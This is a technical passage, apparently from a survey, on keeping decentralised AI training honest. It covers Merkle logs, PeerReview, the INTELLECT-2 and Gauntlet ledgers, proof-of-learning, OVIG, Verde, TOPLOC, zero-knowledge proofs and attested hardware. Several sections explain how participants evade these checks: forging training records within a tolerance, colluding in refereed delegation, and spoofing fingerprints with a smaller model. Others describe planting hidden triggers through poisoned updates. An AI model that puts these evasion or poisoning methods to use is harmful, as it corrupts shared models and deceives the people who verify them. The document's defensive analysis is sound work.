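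A consistency proof shows that entries have only been added to a log, with none changed or removed. Suppose the log had six entries yesterday, and its root combined h1234 with h56. Today it has eight, and the operator supplies h1234, h56 and h78. A reader first combines h1234 with h56 and checks the result against yesterday's root. The reader then combines h56 with h78, combines h1234 with that result, and checks the final hash against today's root. If both match, the first six entries are unchanged. For a log of 1,048,576 entries, such a proof needs at most 21 hashes.

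The best-known use of these proofs is on the web. A browser recognises a bank's site by a certificate from one of many certificate authorities. If an authority issues a certificate to the wrong party, an impostor can pose as the bank. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, a 2021 standard by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, describes public logs of certificates. These logs let the bank find a wrong certificate and complain, but they do not prevent an authority from issuing one. Similarly, a participant in a training network could watch the log for uploads under its own key that it never made, which would suggest that someone had stolen the key.

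### One log, two histories

Inclusion and consistency proofs have a serious gap in that they don't reveal whether a validator is showing different logs to different people, which is known as equivocation, or forking the log. Suppose a validator shows Ana a log in which her upload is entry 500, and shows everyone else a log with a different entry 500. Ana's inclusion proof is valid for the root she received, and both logs can keep growing and pass their own consistency checks.

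The web standard does not solve this problem. Laurie and colleagues write that a log's operator can evade the standard's audits by showing different clients different versions of the log, and that clients must therefore treat each log as a trusted third party.

Readers can expose a fork by comparing the signed roots they received. If Ana and another participant hold different signed roots for the same number of entries, the two signatures prove that the validator created a fork, and anyone can verify them. If the roots cover different numbers of entries, Ana can demand a consistency proof between them, which the validator cannot produce. In Crosby and Wallach's design, participants pass every signed root straight to auditors, who exchange roots among themselves. At least one honest auditor must check each root, but it need not be the same auditor for every root.

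Alternatively, the operator can publish its roots somewhere that everyone reads. A blockchain works well for this because its members already agree on one order of entries. To fork the history, the operator would have to control that agreement or what a particular participant sees of it. A participant that reads the blockchain only through the validator's website is no better protected than Ana.

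### Replaying each participant's log with PeerReview

A log becomes far more useful if somebody compares it with what its owner should have done. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, built a general system for this. It predates decentralised training and works for any network of computers, or nodes, that exchange messages:

1. Every node keeps its own hash-chained log of the messages it sends and receives.
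2. When A sends B a message, it attaches a signed fingerprint of its log. B logs the message and replies with a signed fingerprint of its own log. Each now has evidence that the other recorded the exchange.
3. Both forward these fingerprints to the other node's witnesses, a group of nodes with the job of watching it. The witnesses request the log entries that connect the fingerprints. A node that keeps two logs cannot supply them.
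4. The witnesses feed the logged inputs into a reference implementation, meaning a trusted copy of the software the node should be running, and compare its outputs with those in the log.
5. If a node fails to answer, the witnesses mark it as suspected until it does.

Haeberlen and colleagues prove two guarantees. First, if a node breaks the rules in a way that affects an honest node, the honest nodes will eventually expose or permanently suspect a guilty node, though this may be an accomplice that passed on the effects. Second, honest nodes never expose another honest node or suspect it forever. The distinction between exposure and suspicion would suit a training network well, because exposure requires proof, while a participant whose home connection fails is only suspected until it comes back online and answers.

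In one test, three nodes of an email system denied that a stored file existed, and their witnesses exposed them after the first false reply. In another, 100 computers passed a video stream to one another. A freeloader that refused to forward anything lost access to the stream. One that forwarded data only when its witnesses insisted still received most of the stream, but sent more traffic than if it had cooperated.

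The guarantees depend on several assumptions. Messages must eventually arrive, the software must always produce the same output from the same input, and each node must have an identity that it cannot simply replace. In addition, every dishonest node needs at least one honest witness. If up to a fifth of 100 nodes may be dishonest, certainty requires 20 witnesses per node. Haeberlen and colleagues also give a formula for designers who accept a small probability P that some node has only dishonest witnesses:

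witnesses per node = ln(1 − (1 − P)^(1/N)) / ln(f), rounded up

where N is the number of nodes and f the largest dishonest share. With P at 1%, 100 nodes need 6 witnesses each and 1,000 nodes need 8. In a permissionless network, however, nobody can be sure of f, because one owner may register enough identities to supply all of a node's witnesses.

Replay also adds a lot of traffic and computation. Five witnesses per node raised the average traffic in the email system from 18 to 80.5 kilobits per second. On a file server, two witnesses per node cut throughput to about a third, since each machine also had to repeat the work of two others. A training network that replayed everything with two witnesses per node would likewise use two-thirds of its computing on checks. Graphics processors can also return slightly different results for the same calculation, which an exact comparison would count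 as misconduct. PeerReview's logging is therefore much easier to apply to training than its replay.

### What training networks record, and where

Training networks put short records on a shared ledger and keep the large files elsewhere. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes one example, the training of a 32-billion-parameter model of the same name. Contributors' machines generated answers to mathematics and coding problems, and a trusted central cluster trained the model on those answers. Gauntlet divides its records similarly.

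| | On the ledger | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-2 | The run and its owner, workers' registrations and contributions, an event for each uploaded file | The generated answers, signals that machines are online, versions of the model |
| Gauntlet | Validators' scores, keys for reading each participant's storage | Pseudo-gradients, saved versions of the model |

In INTELLECT-2, each worker signs with its own cryptographic address, so the ledger can attribute contributions to it. When a worker uploads a file, this triggers an event on the ledger, and validators then check the file, partly using commitments to the model's internal calculations. A worker whose file fails the check loses stake and is removed from the run.

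Some of the evidence behind the ledger is less durable than the ledger itself. A central program, the orchestrator, counts the regular signals that show a worker is online, and a worker that misses too many loses its entry on the ledger. The signals are stored in an ordinary database and expire. A worker that wanted to contest its removal could point to the change on the ledger, but perhaps not to the data that justified it. Jaghouar and colleagues acknowledge that the orchestrator requires trust, and plan to replace it.

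The blockchain records the score a Gauntlet validator gave, but checking that score requires outside evidence: the pseudo-gradient, that round's version of the model, the text sample the validator used and the participant's earlier rating. According to Lidin and colleagues, the validator that chose the top participants also supplied the saved versions of the model. Other validators checking its judgement would have had to start from its files or rebuild the model themselves.

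The networks keep pseudo-gradients off the blockchain because of their size. Covenant-72B's 24 uploads a round, at about 2 gigabytes each, came to nearly 50 gigabytes every 21 minutes, or more than 3 terabytes a day. If these had gone on the blockchain, every computer with a full copy would have had to store them all. The hashes of the 24 uploads take up 768 bytes, and a single 32-byte Merkle root covers them all. Lidin and colleagues point out that validators can check files in cloud storage without anyone writing them to the blockchain. The storage provider's timestamps also show who uploaded on time, but the whole network then depends on the provider's reliability.

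A hash is of little use once the file is gone, because nobody can reconstruct a pseudo-gradient from its hash. Suppose somebody discovers a hidden trigger in the model in round 900 and suspects an upload from round 500. If the file still exists, investigators can use the hash to confirm that it is the original, then test it. If the participant has deleted it from its own storage, investigators know which file is missing but not what it contained. An honest participant under suspicion also loses its best defence if the file is gone.

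The model's history is easier to keep. In the first large Gauntlet run, which used simple up-or-down updates, a latecomer could start from a saved version and apply the later combined updates in order. But the combined updates do not show who contributed what. The servers that distributed INTELLECT-2 kept only the last five versions of the model, at 62 gigabytes each. Five are enough for training, which normally discards answers from outdated versions, but rechecking an older answer would require getting a copy of the version that produced it from somewhere else.

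An independent party could store the uploads for as long as disputes remain possible. Haeberlen and colleagues recommend keeping logs for months at least. Half a year of uploads at Covenant's rate would total about 600 terabytes. Keeping only the uploads that the validator accepted would reduce this by almost a third, but it would discard the evidence that a participant needs to contest a rejection.

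### False entries and missing entries

Even a complete log with all its files intact can contain false information. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a heavy gale. Replaying the log doesn't expose the false reading, because it is an input that the station's software handled correctly. A participant could similarly log poisoned text as the text it received. A network can prevent this by assigning the text and publishing its hash in advance, but that doesn't work for claims such as how many hours a machine ran.

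Missing entries are harder to deal with, since a hash chain protects only what somebody put into it. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) addresses omission in a design called the Participation Ledger. The ledger records what members of the public contribute to AI systems for city planning, such as prompts, ratings and reports of problems, and links each contribution to the changes it led to. Mushkani's main worry about dishonesty is that a system's maintainers will record a change but leave out the contributions behind it, or list only the convenient ones.

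The Participation Ledger uses hash-chained entries, which an organisation can keep without a public blockchain, and stores sensitive material separately under its hash. To guard against omissions, it lets contributors' representatives co-sign changes, or block the release of a change that lacks the required links. Nobody has yet tried the design in a working public service. Mushkani concedes that it cannot ensure that everything relevant is recorded. It only makes omissions easier to find for someone with the means and motive to look.

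Training by averaging allows a stronger version of the release rule, because anyone can repeat the averaging. If a validator's list of uploads leaves out one that went into the new model, the repeated average will not match that model. This check does not help a participant whose upload the validator wrongly ignored, because that upload never affected the model.

Such a participant needs a receipt. In Laurie and colleagues' standard, a log that accepts a certificate returns a signed timestamp, which is evidence against the operator if the certificate is later missing from the log. If a validator refuses to issue a receipt, PeerReview has the participant send the message through the validator's witnesses, who suspect the validator until it acknowledges the message.

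An operator might also hide entries when somebody searches the log. Crosby and Wallach deal with this by adding labels to the Merkle tree. If the log labels each rejected upload, it also labels every branch above it. The operator can then list all rejections and prove that the branches it skipped contain none. This works only if whoever entered the uploads labelled them correctly.

### When the record-keeper is a suspect

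*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes an architecture for investigating harm caused by groups of AI agents, which nobody has built yet. It assumes that the suspects produce the record. The most dangerous opponent it considers is a colluding recorder, who controls part of the logging system and can omit, reorder or invent entries.

HANSARD places recording devices outside the agents' control at five points that an agent must pass through to act, such as sending a message or using a tool. Each device numbers its entries. If entries 41 and 43 arrive without 42, the gap immediately raises an alarm. The numbering does not cover channels that the devices cannot monitor, so an agreement between two participants in a private chat would leave no gap.

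Numbering also fails if a dishonest recorder numbers only the entries it chooses to keep. Sardianos and colleagues argue that nobody can defeat such a recorder inside a system that one party controls. The best available defence is for independent parties to keep separate records, so that a false entry in one contradicts the others. Training networks already have some separate records. When a validator claims that an upload arrived late, the cloud provider's timestamp may show otherwise. But no contradiction appears if the provider supports the false claim or the validator also runs the storage.

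A group can also spread its misconduct across its members so that none seems responsible, which Sardianos and colleagues call attribution laundering. Suppose three accomplices each submit an update that plants the same hidden trigger, and any one of these updates would have been enough. Each accomplice can then truthfully say that the harm would have happened even if it had not taken part.

To detect this pattern, HANSARD compares the effect of removing everyone with the effects of removing one member at a time. If v(S) is the reduction in the probability of harm when the members of group S do nothing, the measure is

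ρ = [v(everyone) − sum of v(each member alone)] / v(everyone)

Three simple cases with three suspects, where the harm is otherwise certain, give these values:

| | Effect of removing each one | Effect of removing all three | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One culprit acted alone | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Any one of the three was enough | 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The harm needed all three | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | −2 |

A value near 1 indicates that the group caused the harm although no single member was decisive. This is not evidence of a conspiracy, because, as Sardianos and colleagues note, backup machines added for reliability produce the same pattern. Pluralis-8B had several machines at every stage so that the run could continue without any one of them. The measure is also untested, and applying it to a training run would mean repeating part of the training without each suspect, and then without all of them.

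An accomplice may also act as a backup. If B was ready to plant the trigger in case A failed, removing A changes nothing, because B steps in. HANSARD handles this by replaying the events without A while holding B to what it really did, which was nothing. The trigger is then never planted, which shows A's responsibility. This method does not help when A and B both planted the trigger, because B's real actions leave it in place. Investigators have to remove both to see any effect.

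Sardianos and colleagues match the strength of an accusation to the evidence behind it. An account pieced together from logs may suggest where to look, but does not count as evidence. A sealed and complete record from one witness supports a description of what happened. Saying what caused the harm also requires replays, and naming a responsible party further requires confirmation from independent witnesses under separate control. By this standard, a validator's own log could never be enough to name a cheat, even if every hash is valid. The network would have to arrange the other witnesses before the run starts, since nobody can add them afterwards.

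## Checking that the recorded work was really done

Even a perfect ledger can list a pseudo-gradient that nobody trained, so a validator also has to examine the computation itself.

The most direct way to check recorded work is re-execution: repeating the training from the same model, text and settings and comparing the results. Re-executing the work of all the roughly 24 participants in a Covenant-72B round would take another 24 or so machines with eight processors each, doubling the hardware. Researchers have looked for ways to get most of the assurance with less hardware, usually by relying on trust in something else.

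### Proof-of-learning and its forgeries

An early attempt came from Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*. They wanted model owners to be able to prove that a stolen model was theirs, and also to let an organiser check the work of hired machines. In a training network, their method would go like this:

1. While training, the participant saves the model's parameters every k steps. It also records the settings, which examples it used in each step, and hashes of those examples.
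2. The validator looks for the intervals between saved versions in which the parameters changed most.
3. For each of these intervals, it loads the first saved version, repeats the k steps and measures the distance between its result and the participant's next saved version.
4. It accepts the work if every distance is below a fixed tolerance, δ.

The tolerance is necessary because two computers doing the same training rarely get exactly the same numbers, and small differences grow as training continues. Jia and colleagues demonstrated this with a small image classifier. When they repeated a single step, the error was about 0.1% of the distance between two independently trained models, but when they repeated the whole run from the same starting point, with the data in the same order, it was about 96% of that distance. A validator therefore has to check short intervals. Saving the model about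 once per pass through the data was enough in these experiments, and many developers do that anyway. But for a model of Covenant's size, each saved version would take up 288 gigabytes at full precision.

The method is only secure if forging a record takes at least as much work as training. Jia and colleagues tested several ways of forging one and found none that saved work, but they could not prove that none exists. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) soon challenged the method's security with the first published attacks. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), Fang, Jia and colleagues could not get one of these attacks to work, and found that another succeeded only if the validator checked overly long intervals. However, they also found attacks of their own that took much less work.

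One of these exploits the fixed tolerance. The forger fills the record with changes so small that the validator's recalculation cannot differ from them by more than δ. This takes almost no computing and passes even if the validator repeats every step. Another exploits the rule for choosing intervals. The forger knows that the validator will check the intervals with the largest changes, so it does real work in those and invents the rest.

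Both attacks start from a finished model and construct a false training history for it. Someone who copies a pseudo-gradient in a training network is in a similar position, because they can work out from the stolen file roughly where the victim's training ended and only need a plausible path to that point.

Fang and colleagues found that a tolerance proportional to the size of each change stopped all the attacks known at the time, but they concluded that nobody can prove such a scheme secure without a better understanding of how training behaves. Checking intervals chosen at random would counter a forger who prepares only the largest changes. It would also take little time. In *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024), checking 50 of 1,000 stages took each validator 6.1% of the training time. The only attack that sometimes succeeded in those tests was training honestly for most stages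 and faking the rest.

### Random audits with a measured tolerance

Optimistic verification means accepting work by default and checking only part of it, or only when somebody objects. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) applies this to cases where a company pays an outside provider to fine-tune a model. The customer first publishes the whole recipe, including the order of the data and the random seeds. The provider trains the model, saves its state at regular intervals and publishes a Merkle root of the saved states. A random draw then selects the intervals that a committee will repeat. Because the draw happens only after the root is published, the provider cannot prepare for the audit.

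OVIG also replaces the single tolerance with several limits. At the end of an interval, the committee computes one gradient from its own version of the parameters and another from the provider's version, using the same batch of data, and compares the two gradients value by value. Half of the values may differ by at most one amount, for example, and 90% by at most another. A single overall distance can hide a large change to a few parameters, which someone planting a hidden behaviour might want to make. Su and colleagues set the limits by running honest training on ten kinds of processor. For the attack tests, they added a safety margin by tripling the largest differences they saw.

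In tests, OVIG caught every case of skipped data, outdated updates, reduced precision and altered inputs. The tests also included a simulated attacker who knew the limits and tried to change particular answers while staying within them. The attacker never succeeded against OVIG but did get past proof-of-learning. The audits added 14.3% to the computation. Saving the state every 2,000 steps instead of every step reduced storage by a factor of 1,996. A Covenant round has only 30 steps, so a validator could treat a whole round as one short interval.

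Honest providers occasionally failed the checks. When Su and colleagues reused limits in settings for which they had not calibrated them, an average of 0.055% of honest intervals exceeded the limits, rising to 1.1% in the worst case, after a change of dataset. Suppose a network checks one interval from each of 20 honest participants every 21 minutes, and the errors are independent. At the average rate, one of the 20 would fail about every 32 hours. At the worst rate, at least one would fail in about a fifth of the rounds. A network that expelled participants after one failed check would soon lose honest ones.

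The method also requires that most of the committee be honest and that the committee have access to the training data. Su and colleagues exclude attacks on the optimiser's internal state, the running averages that many training methods use to choose the next step. Their largest language model had 4 billion parameters. The results are encouraging, but they come from fine-tuning by a single provider, and nobody has yet shown that the same limits would work for an open run of 72 billion parameters.

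### Letting two participants check each other

A network needs no tolerance when comparing results if honest computers always produce identical ones. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) uses this for refereed delegation, in which two or more participants run the same program and a referee steps in only if their answers differ. The referee can be a very low-powered computer, and it will accept the correct answer as long as at least one participant is honest.

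The idea is older than Verde, and an earlier version for ordinary programs by Canetti, Riva and Rothblum shows most clearly why the referee has so little to do. Suppose Ana and Ben each train for 1,024 steps from the same model and end up with different results. They agree at the start and disagree at the end, so there must be a step at which they first part ways. The referee asks both for a hash of their model at the halfway point. If the hashes match, the problem lies in the second half, and if they differ, it already arose in the first half. Each question halves the disputed range, and since 1,024 is 2^10, ten rounds always suffice. If Ben cheated at step 700, the search goes like this:

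| Round | Step at which the referee compares hashes | Match? | Steps still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | Yes | 513 to 1,024 |
| 2 | 768 | No | 513 to 768 |
| 3 | 640 | Yes | 641 to 768 |
| 4 | 704 | No | 641 to 704 |
| 5 | 672 | Yes | 673 to 704 |
| 6 | 688 | Yes | 689 to 704 |
| 7 | 696 | Yes | 697 to 704 |
| 8 | 700 | No | 697 to 700 |
| 9 | 698 | Yes | 699 to 700 |
| 10 | 699 | Yes | 700 |

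The referee now needs to repeat only step 700. A dispute over a million steps would take 20 rounds.

Verde reduces the number of rounds by having participants send many hashes at once. With 32 per round, two rounds are enough for 1,024 steps. Participants save a limited number of versions of the model during training. If a dispute arises, they repeat the disputed stretch and save versions at shorter intervals. With 20 saved versions at each level, they repeat less than 6% of the training. Saving 100 reduces this to about 1%, but increases the storage needed for a model with 8 billion parameters from a few hundred gigabytes to a few terabytes.

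Even one training step can be too much for a small referee to recompute, so Verde continues the search inside the step. A step is a long sequence of operators, single mathematical operations such as multiplying two matrices. Both participants hash the inputs and outputs of every operator, and the referee finds the first operator for which their records differ. If they disagree about which operation belongs there, the referee checks the published model. If they disagree about an input, it traces the input back to the earlier result or saved version it came from. The referee performs the operation itself only if they agree on everything except the output. According to Arun and colleagues, this takes about a hundredth of the computing power needed to run the model.

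These checks depend on honest participants getting exactly the same numbers, which graphics processors normally don't guarantee. They round after every addition, so the order of the additions matters. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits can get either 100 or 101 when it adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Different models of graphics processor split long sums differently among their thousands of small computing units, so their results can differ.

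Arun and colleagues wrote a software library called RepOps that fixes the order. Each entry in the product of two matrices is a sum of many small products. RepOps computes different entries at the same time, because they do not affect one another, but adds up the products within each entry in a set sequence. This limits how much the processor can do at once. Training a language model with 1 billion parameters took 67% longer with RepOps on an A100, a datacentre processor, and 374% longer on the much weaker T4.

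Since two participants do the same work, together they use about 3.3 times the computation of one normal run on A100s (2 × 1.67) and 9.5 times on T4s (2 × 4.74). This is far less than a cryptographic proof, which Arun and colleagues estimate takes at least 10,000 times the original computation, but it is still a lot for a network meant to compete with datacentres. The published version of RepOps also supports only 32-bit numbers and one processor per participant, whereas Covenant's participants needed eight each.

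Another approach, by Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, is to calculate with extra digits and record some of the rounding decisions so that a checker can follow them. Arun and colleagues report that this slows training by only 20% to 40%, but produces 18 megabytes of rounding data per step for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. It also assumes that hardware differences affect only the extra digits.

The most serious weakness of refereed delegation is collusion. If both participants return the same false result, no dispute arises and the referee never checks the work. An owner who controls a fifth of the identities in a large network would control both members of a randomly chosen pair about 4% of the time, and all members of a group of three about 0.8% of the time. Larger groups make this less likely, but each extra member has to repeat the full computation.

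### Fingerprints of generated text

Checking takes far less computation when participants generate text instead of training the model, as the workers in INTELLECT-2 did. The main risk was that a worker would save money by running a smaller or less precise model than the one it was assigned.

The check against this, called TOPLOC, uses the model's hidden states. Before choosing each token, a language model turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, its final hidden state, and uses it to calculate a probability for every possible next token. A different model would produce different numbers. Jaghouar and colleagues had each worker record a fingerprint of these states for every 32 tokens. A trusted validator then ran the finished answer through the correct model and compared the fingerprints. The fingerprint is a hash that gives similar results for similar inputs, so it tolerates the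 small rounding differences between processors but still detects a different model. An ordinary hash would change completely with the slightest difference in rounding.

Recording the fingerprints slowed the workers by about 1%, and checking the text was up to 100 times faster than generating it. Checking is faster because a model has to write one token at a time, since each token depends on the ones before it, whereas the validator already has the whole text and can process all the tokens together. Training steps can't be checked faster this way, because repeating a step on the same text takes as much computation as the original.

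TOPLOC alone would miss a worker who saves compute by generating the answer with a small model, then runs the finished text through the correct model, as the validator does, to get valid fingerprints. To detect this, the validator also checks the probability that the correct model assigns to each token. If the correct model generated the text, most tokens have a high probability, and the number of tokens falls smoothly as probability decreases. A smaller model will sometimes produce tokens to which the correct model assigns a very low probability, which creates a second cluster near zero.

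Workers might also pick easy problems, or ones they had already answered. The INTELLECT-2 software therefore selects the problems from a seed, which is a number that determines the outcome of a random draw:

seed = worker's address × training step + number of answers already submitted in this step

The validator can recompute the seed to see which problems the worker should have received, so a worker with one address cannot choose its own problems. Someone who can register many addresses could still calculate in advance which of them will get the easiest problems, so the rule depends on the network's defences against Sybil attacks.

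Other checks look for answers that stop too early, since long answers take more computation to produce. An answer must either reach the maximum length or finish with an end token to which the correct model gave a probability above 10%. An honest worker will occasionally draw the end token when its probability is lower, and will fail this check. The validators also check that the rewards a worker reports lie within a permitted range, but this check alone would not expose a false reward inside the range.

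An honest worker could also fail verification because its copy of the model was corrupted during download. Each worker therefore hashes the model after downloading it and compares the result with the hash that the central cluster published. If they differ, the worker discards the copy and waits for the next version. This check takes little compute, prevents false positives, and would work just as well in a network that trains by averaging.

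### Proving the work mathematically

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the private data used. A validator can check such a proof in a fraction of a second, without needing a second participant or a committee. For training, the proof would show that the participant started from an agreed model, used the data it had committed to, and followed the agreed steps to the submitted result. It would not show that the data were harmless, because a participant who trains correctly on poisoned text of its own choosing can still produce a valid proof.

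Many of these proofs translate the computation into polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree 100 can agree at no more than 100 points. If the participant makes a false claim, the claimed polynomial differs from the true one, and a validator who tests them at one point chosen at random from a billion billion will almost certainly notice. This takes the validator very little work, but the participant has to express every multiplication and addition of the training step in this form, which takes an enormous amount of computation.

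Proofs of training are still slow to produce. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system, Kaizen, that needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a small image classifier. Proofs are faster for fine-tuning methods that freeze most of the model and train only a small add-on, called an adapter. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step, depending on the size of the adapter. A combined proof for 10,000 steps took 132 milliseconds to check, but at those speeds the individual proofs would have taken between 47 and 87 hours to produce. VeriLoRA needed about 250 seconds to prove one adapter step for a model with 13 billion parameters. By comparison, a Covenant participant finished a full training step for a model more than five times as large in about 40 seconds, though with much more powerful hardware. The survey *Crypto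 x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes proofs of training as prototypes.

Liang and colleagues avoid most of this computation by proving a finished model's loss instead. The trainer commits to the model before an auditor picks the test text, so the trainer cannot tailor the model to it. The trainer then proves what loss the model achieves on that text. The main operations took 41 to 59 seconds to prove for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. But the proof only shows how good the model is, not that the trainer did the work, so someone who stole the model would pass. In a network like Covenant's, validators have the model and can measure the loss themselves. The method would be more useful if participants wanted to keep their models secret.

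Another difficulty is that most proof systems calculate with whole numbers, whereas processors use rounded fractions, so the proof covers a slightly different computation from the one that took place. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, November 2026) presents an efficient type of proof in which both sides may round. If the claimed result is within, for example, 0.001 of the exact one, an honest participant always passes, and if it is off by more than 0.01, any participant fails with high probability. There is no guarantee for errors in between. A cheat might try to exploit the permitted error at every stage, so Das and colleagues set the limits by working backwards from the last check, so that a large error at the start cannot shrink unnoticed. The result is theoretical, and calculations with more successive layers of operations need more digits.

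Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang give the most optimistic cost estimate in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, a June 2026 proposal. They expect that verification with zero-knowledge proofs would add roughly 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion parameters, and that a working demonstration is about three years away. Other researchers had earlier estimated that such proofs would multiply the cost by about 500,000.

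Most of the saving comes from proving only samples. The trainer hashes intermediate results at every step, and an auditor later picks a step and some random entries from its matrices. The trainer must then prove that it calculated those entries correctly. If a share p of the entries is wrong, the chance that k random picks miss all of them is (1 − p)^k. In an example from Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, p is 1% and k is 4,605, which makes the chance about 1 in 10^20. But if only one entry in 10,000 is wrong, the same number of picks misses it 63% of the time. Sampling is therefore very good at catching a trainer who skipped the work, but much less reliable at catching a small, deliberate change.

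The proposal also requires exactly repeatable training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the overhead at 1.6% to 8.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight processors of the same type, far below that of RepOps, which has to produce identical results on different types. A network could get this lower overhead by admitting only one type of processor, but that would exclude everyone else. The rest of the design fits decentralised training poorly, because an independent device has to observe the traffic between machines inside a datacentre, and a participant with a single computer at home has no such traffic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list training across several datacentres among 13 open problems, and consider proving the backward pass at a useful scale the riskiest of them.

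### Trusting the machine

Attested hardware replaces the proof with a signature from a chip. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. When a program starts in a protected area, the chip hashes the program and signs the hash. A validator then checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved training software. If the chip works as intended, this process, called attestation, shows that a genuine processor is running the right program and that the machine's owner cannot interfere. The program can then sign its own results. Attestation takes far less computing than repeating or proving the work.

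As with a proof, the correct program may have run on poisoned text. The bigger problem is that the method works only if the chip's secrets stay secret. Su and colleagues cite recent research showing that AI programs in protected hardware can still be attacked through the chip's internal workings and through the host computer. A cloud company can at least lock the building, but in a decentralised network the suspect owns the machine and can open it and experiment for as long as it likes. If the suspect extracts a signing key, it can attest to work that never happened, with signatures that look the same as genuine ones.

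Attestation also gives the manufacturers a central role in a network meant to be decentralised. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that a handful of companies control this technology, and estimate that chips designed for verification would take six to ten years to deploy. Participants whose processors don't support attestation could not join.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) attempts something similar in software. The system takes a fingerprint of the model before and after every update, links the fingerprints in a hash chain and repeats randomly chosen updates. To make each fingerprint, it multiplies the parameters by a fixed set of random numbers and hashes the result. A cheat can change the model without changing the fingerprint only by altering many parameters at once, which makes the change easier to detect when the system repeats an update. For a model with 2 billion parameters,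 the system increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%.

The practical version relies on a deliberately scrambled program that runs on the trainer's own computer and signs the records. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot imitate this program or extract its code. That may be reasonable for their main purpose of making claims in research papers more trustworthy, but on a network that pays out every few minutes, someone would have a strong reason to reverse-engineer the program. Liu and Sharma also describe a version that replaces the scrambled program with cryptographic proofs, which again require a lot of computation.

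### When the better method fails the check

Checks for exact execution rule out the better methods that Gauntlet's loss-based score rewards. Verde would identify a participant who improved on the training recipe as the party that departed from the program, and OVIG would probably reject that participant's work too. Both check only whether the participant followed the recipe, so they cannot distinguish a better method from fraud.

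Participants could register their own training recipes in advance. Proof-of-learning already works a little like this, since the participant records its settings and the validator repeats the training with them. In the design of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the recipe can stay private, so an inventor would not have to reveal it. But a lazy participant could register a recipe that does almost nothing and follow it perfectly. The network would still have to measure whether the result improved the model, which brings back all the problems of measuring the loss. It would make more sense to pay for the measured improvement, and to repeat the declared work when there is reason to doubt it was done.

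| Method | What a pass shows | What the network must trust | Extra cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-learning | The checked steps can be repeated approximately | An honest validator and a well-chosen tolerance | 6.1% of training time per validator in a 2024 version | Cheap forgeries defeated the original |
| OVIG | The sampled intervals match the recipe within measured limits | A mostly honest committee | 14.3% more computing | Rejects a few honest participants |
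| Verde with RepOps | Nobody disputes the result, or the referee has settled the dispute | At least one honest participant per task | About 3.3 to 9.5 times one normal run | Collusion between all participants on a task |
| TOPLOC and related checks | The right model probably wrote the text | A trusted validator | About 1% for the worker, and checking up to 100 times faster than generating | Does not apply to training steps |
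| Zero-knowledge proofs of training | The participant carried out the stated steps on the stated data | The cryptography | 17 to 250 seconds per adapter step | Too slow for full training of large models |
| Attested hardware | A genuine chip ran the approved program | The manufacturer and the chip's secrecy | Little computing, but special processors | The suspect has the chip in its hands |

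## Adaptive throttling of suspicious participants

Checks on a participant's work often raise a suspicion without settling it. A participant may narrowly miss a tolerance, drop out mid-round or submit an update very unlike the others, and any of these could be an attack or bad luck. Throttling means reducing how often or how strongly a participant can affect the network while its conduct is in doubt. It is adaptive if the restriction tightens as suspicion grows and loosens once the participant behaves normally again.

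Throttling singles out one participant on weaker evidence than a penalty requires, so it should be temporary and do little harm to an innocent participant. Three other measures can look similar. A fixed limit, such as ten requests a minute, applies to everyone, whatever they have done. Robust aggregation, which combines updates so that a few bad ones can't dominate the result, also applies the same rule to everyone. A penalty, such as taking a deposit, follows established misconduct.

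A network can restrict a suspect in four ways:

| What the network restricts | How | What an honest suspect loses |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | Answers fewer of them per minute | Time, and perhaps a deadline |
| Share of the aggregate | Gives its update less weight in the average | Influence on the model |
| Task assignments | Sends it less work, or work that is easy to check | Income |
| Rewards | Pays less, or pays later | Income, perhaps only for a while |

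Gauntlet throttles rewards by multiplying part of a participant's score by 0.75 after a failed check. INTELLECT-2 has a good way to throttle assignments, although there the workers rate the servers. According to Jaghouar and colleagues, a worker chooses among the relay servers that distribute the model in proportion to each one's success rate times its bandwidth, so a server that fails a few downloads gets fewer requests. A "healing factor" also sends an occasional request to neglected servers. Without it, a server with a bad score might never get the chance to improve it, and the same would be true of a participant that no longer received any work.

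### Limits on requests and messages

The usual way to limit requests is a token bucket. Suppose each participant has a bucket that holds up to 20 tokens and gains one per second, and each request uses one. A participant with a full bucket can make 20 requests at once, but then only one per second, so it can make at most 3,620 in an hour. This limit is fixed if everyone has the same bucket, but the network can throttle a suspect by slowing its refill, for example to one token every ten seconds, which lowers the maximum to 380.

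INTELLECT-2 limited the requests its relay servers accepted from each IP address. The web server it used, nginx, has a similar mechanism called a leaky bucket, which queues requests and releases them at a steady rate. A firewall also admitted only workers active in the run, and let the operators quickly block any that misbehaved. Per-address limits take few resources to enforce and don't require judging anyone's work. But several participants at one university may share an address and use up each other's allowance, and an attacker can get a larger allowance by using many addresses.

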